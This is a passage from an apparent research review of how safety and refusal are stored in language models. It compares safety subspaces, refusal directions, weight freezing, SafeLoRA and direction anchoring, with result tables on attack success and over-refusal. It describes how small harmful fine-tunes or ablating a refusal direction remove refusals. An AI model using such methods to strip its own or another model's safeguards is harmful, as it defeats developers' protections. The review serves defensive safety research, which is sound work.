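W_new  =  W_chat + U Uᵀ Δ
```

The tested subspace contained about the same share of the harmful update as of the useful one, measured by squared size, and a random subspace with as many dimensions contained just as much. A subspace specific to safety should contain much of the harmful update and little of the useful one.

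Parts of equal size can still have unequal effects on behaviour. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5, and each arrow points from the chat model's value to the fully fine-tuned model's.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
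| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful training alike, so they are directions in which any training has a large effect. The results for the two smallest models fit this well. In the three larger models, the top directions had clearly more effect than random ones on harmfulness but hardly more on mathematics. The gains in mathematics were small, so chance may explain some of this difference, but the top directions could still matter somewhat more for safety than for other things.

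In another experiment, they fine-tuned the chat models on a mixture of 20% harmful examples and 80% mathematics problems, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell no faster than when they removed random directions, while accuracy in mathematics fell faster. A developer who used this subspace as a filter would lose much of the intended improvement in mathematics.

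Ponkshe and colleagues also used subspace similarity to measure how much the main directions of different updates overlap. From each update, they took enough directions to account for a chosen share of its squared size. Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways. If both act on the same safety directions, their updates should still overlap strongly, because reversing an update doesn't change the subspace it spans. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates didn't have the largest overlap in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates typically overlapped more.

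The training set-up may explain part of this result. The useful and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same settings, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer training of the base model. Updates that start from the same model may overlap regardless of what they teach. Comparing the mathematics update with one from another harmless task, such as writing poetry, would show how large this overlap is.

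A shared starting point can't explain a second set of results, in which Ponkshe and colleagues did their own safety training on base models. There, the useful update overlapped most with the safety update. But the safety training lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74, so the update may not reveal much about where safety sits in a model that refuses reliably.

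Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested SafeLoRA, a defence that relies on such a subspace. SafeLoRA compares each fine-tuning update with the difference between the chat and base versions, and projects the update onto that difference if the two are too dissimilar. After Llama-3-8B had learned three ordinary tasks, SafeLoRA lowered attack success from 38.3% to 20.3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous from 11.1% to 43.7%.

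Before fine-tuning, these two rates were 5.8% and 72.4%. SafeLoRA therefore moved the model a little over halfway back to its original behaviour on both measures, as if it had undone half of the fine-tuning without distinguishing good changes from bad. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure how well the model still performed the new tasks, which would help test this explanation. In Mistral-7B, the same setting didn't lower attack success at all.

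### The apparent conflict with refusal directions

Ponkshe and colleagues also report finding no distinct safety subspace in the activations, which seems to contradict the work on refusal directions. They ran models on mathematics problems, harmful questions and toxic statements, with 5,000 prompts of each kind. They recorded the residual stream at the last generated token and compared the main directions of the activations for each kind of prompt. The directions for harmful questions and toxic statements did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

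This comparison can miss a direction that controls refusal. Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first two are each 10 or −10, and all four combinations occur on both harmful and harmless prompts. The third is 1 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. The model refuses when the third coordinate is positive, so setting it to zero stops every refusal. The first two coordinates account for 99.5% of the squared length, so the main directions are the same for both kinds of prompt. Including the third coordinate doesn't reveal a difference, because 1 and −1 lie on the same line and so span the same subspace.

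The comparison of weight updates has the same weakness, since a small part of an update can have a large effect on refusal. Overlap between the largest parts is evidence that those parts aren't specific to safety, but it doesn't rule out a small part that is specific to safety.

In reply to this apparent conflict, Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that strongly control refusal in a given checkpoint, for given prompts. They call this local control. It doesn't establish that the directions serve only safety, or that they stay the same when the weights change. Ponkshe and colleagues point out that defences such as SafeLoRA assume more than local control. The reply removes most of the conflict, because the low-rank claim also concerns a single model. Their results count against using that claim to justify protecting a fixed subspace during training.

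Removing a direction is a more sensitive test of its specificity than measuring overlap. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), removing the refusal direction left multiple-choice answers essentially unchanged on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, but made the model less likely to refuse open-ended questions that it usually refused. The direction therefore contributes to refusing such questions but isn't needed for the knowledge that WMDP tests.

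The direction may be too specific to represent refusal in general. Joad and colleagues computed one direction by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, and another by comparing refused harmless requests with answered harmless ones. The average cosine between the two kinds of direction was about 0.10. Protecting the usual refusal direction might therefore preserve refusals of harmful requests but not a model's other refusals, though a developer may want to remove some of those.

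### Weights that separate during safety training

Orgad and colleagues found much clearer separation in weights that help a model produce harmful answers. They removed more and more of these weights and compared how fast the model lost that ability and its accuracy on trivia questions. If the two depend on separate weights, the ability to produce harmful answers should fall well before trivia accuracy does. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the separation was clearer in the chat version than in the base version.

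Orgad and colleagues traced how this separation develops in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from successive training stages. Through supervised training on example answers, removing the weights worked mainly by making the model refuse, and the effect collapsed when they disabled refusal. From the next stage on, in which the model learned from preferences between answers, removing the weights also damaged the model's ability to give harmful answers.

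Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed no separation once Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal. This suggests that safety training matters, though later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind. They acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could distinguish between the two explanations.

Different abilities related to harm also depended on fairly separate weights. Removing the weights for harmful answers largely spared the model's ability to refuse, to recognise harmful requests and to explain why they are harmful. Removing the weights for refusal left the ability to produce harmful answers intact.

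These results are compatible with the overlapping subspaces that Ponkshe and colleagues found. They chose directions by the size of a weight change, not by its estimated effect on behaviour, and 0.001% of the weights would probably contribute almost nothing to that size. Orgad and colleagues' main result also concerns a region that developers would want to remove, not protect.

Chen and colleagues found less separation among MLP units. The units that changed most in safety training overlapped significantly with those that changed most in helpfulness training, while the units for abilities such as reasoning were distinct. Setting the shared units to their activity after helpfulness training made the model less safe, and setting them to their activity after safety training made it less helpful. The researchers suggest this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes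 with safety training.

Safety and helpfulness differ in how active these shared units are. Freezing a unit's weights doesn't hold its activity constant, because that also depends on what earlier layers write to the residual stream. Fine-tuning on helpful answers could therefore push shared units towards a less safe pattern of activity without changing any of their weights.

### Freezing weights

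Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing safety weights preserves refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from a standard instruction dataset while keeping the weights with the highest safety scores fixed. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
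| 9.6% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 28.8% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48.1% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67.3% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing 9.6% of the weights made almost no difference, although these probably included nearly all the weights whose removal had destroyed refusal. With 100 examples, even freezing two-thirds of the model lowered attack success only from 0.94 to 0.89.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. It could also outweigh that mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when a score is positive, and the safety weights contribute 3 and the other weights −1, for a total of 2. Removing the safety weights leaves −1, so the model complies. Fine-tuning could instead leave the 3 unchanged and shift the rest to −4, which also brings the total to −1. The safety weights are necessary for refusal in the original model, but freezing them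 doesn't guarantee that the fine-tuned model will refuse.

Freezing whole layers also gives unreliable protection. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, SPPFT. In Llama-2-7B, it lowered attack success after ordinary fine-tuning from 61% to 47%, but it also lowered accuracy on the new task from 66.0% to 59.6%. When the training data included 100 harmful examples, attack success was higher with the layers frozen (76%) than without freezing (67%).

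A model can lose its refusals even when every original weight stays fixed. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained only small added modules that edit its activations. Training on ten harmful examples rapidly weakened refusal, as it did with LoRA. The sparse-weights claim can therefore be true of the original model without giving developers a reliable way to preserve the model's behaviour.

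Removing weights can have a more lasting effect than freezing them, depending on what the model is trained on next. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for harmful answers, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the model's ability to give them, although some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

They had more success against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad advice starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. They identified weights that contribute to this side effect and removed them before the fine-tuning. The model still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less elsewhere. Removing weights found with one kind of bad advice, such as medical, usually also worked for another, such as financial. Removal may last better against side effects of training than against behaviour that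 the training directly teaches.

### Drift and anchoring of the refusal direction

A refusal direction isn't stored as a parameter, so developers can't freeze it directly. Researchers recompute it after fine-tuning and measure its cosine with the original. A value below 1 suggests drift, but part of the change may come from the choice of prompts. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from 100 small random samples, its cosine with a reference direction averaged 0.96 and fell as low as 0.90. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports similarly high values for most models, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in some early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B. A cosine of 0.95 is therefore weak evidence of drift, as is 0.75 in some layers. Using the same prompts before and after training should reduce this noise.

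Du and colleagues found that the direction drifted in all three chat models they fine-tuned on a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. It moved most in the first pass through the data and kept moving during the remaining nine. The drift was strong in the deeper layers of every model.

To test whether drift contributes to the loss of safety, Du and colleagues penalised changes in how much of the original direction r̂ each activation contained:

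```
loss  =  task loss + α × sum of | x_now · r̂ − x_start · r̂ |
```

The sum covers all layers and all tokens of the training answers, and each layer has its own r̂. The table gives the average attack success rate for a weak penalty throughout training, and for a strong penalty that they applied only at the start:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No penalty | Weak penalty throughout | Strong early penalty | Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
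|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

Anchoring the direction kept every model safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, with accuracy on the new task within about one percentage point. But without safety examples, all three models were still clearly less safe than before fine-tuning. Strongly penalizing changes to the direction throughout training improved safety further but made the model worse at the new task.

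These results fit the idea that drift causes some of the damage. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the penalty keeps activations close to their starting values in general. Applying the same penalty to a direction from an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus informal text, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri anchored a multi-dimensional refusal subspace. Ordinary LoRA training on ten harmful examples moved the subspace away from its original position as attack success rose. In the modules they trained, they penalised only the part of each edit that lay inside the original subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success was then at most 2%, compared with 69% to 75% for LoRA. Accuracy on school mathematics was also lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.76.

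The comparison with LoRA doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because LoRA also changes the model's weights and these modules don't. But without the penalty, the modules also weakened refusal quickly, so the penalty probably accounts for much of the benefit. The ten examples directly taught the model to comply, and the penalty blocked an obvious way to learn this. With more examples, training might find another way.

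### When the direction stays but the behaviour changes

Similarity to the original direction is a poor predictor of safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German news summaries and science questions, one after another. In some versions, they mixed in 500 reminder examples pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers. They trained the model either on these responses or to match the original model's predictions for them.

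After training, they computed each model's refusal direction again, and then removed this new direction to see how many refusals it stopped:

| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Attack success | Refusals stopped by removing the model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.00 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, new tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% | None (refusals rose) |
| Mistral, trained on reminder responses | 0.72 | 1.0% | 19% |
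| Mistral, matched to original predictions | 0.98 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama, original | 1.00 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, new tasks only | 0.89 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, trained on reminder responses | 0.83 | 1.2% | 6% |
| Llama, matched to original predictions | 0.99 | 4.9% | 71% |

The direction moved about equally far in two of the Mistral models, yet one gave harmful answers to most requests and the other to almost none. The model whose direction changed least also kept most of the original's unsafe behaviour. Preserving a direction can at best preserve the model's earlier behaviour, and the original Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests.

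Training on the reminder responses also made the models refuse many more harmless questions. On one standard set of such questions, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

That increase may help explain the 6% in the table. Llama's new direction still had a cosine of 0.83 with the original, but removing it hardly affected refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed each direction by difference-in-means, and their harmless questions came from the set that Llama now refused more often. Subtracting the means cancels any push towards refusal that is equally strong for harmful and harmless prompts, so the resulting direction would not include it.

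They removed only one direction per model, computed at a single fixed layer, and tested the effect on 60 prompts. As they point out, a different direction or layer might now control refusal. So the low-rank claim could hold for both the original and the fine-tuned Llama, but with different directions. A developer who relies on a refusal direction for monitoring or protection would need to find it again after each round of training and check by intervention that it controls refusal.
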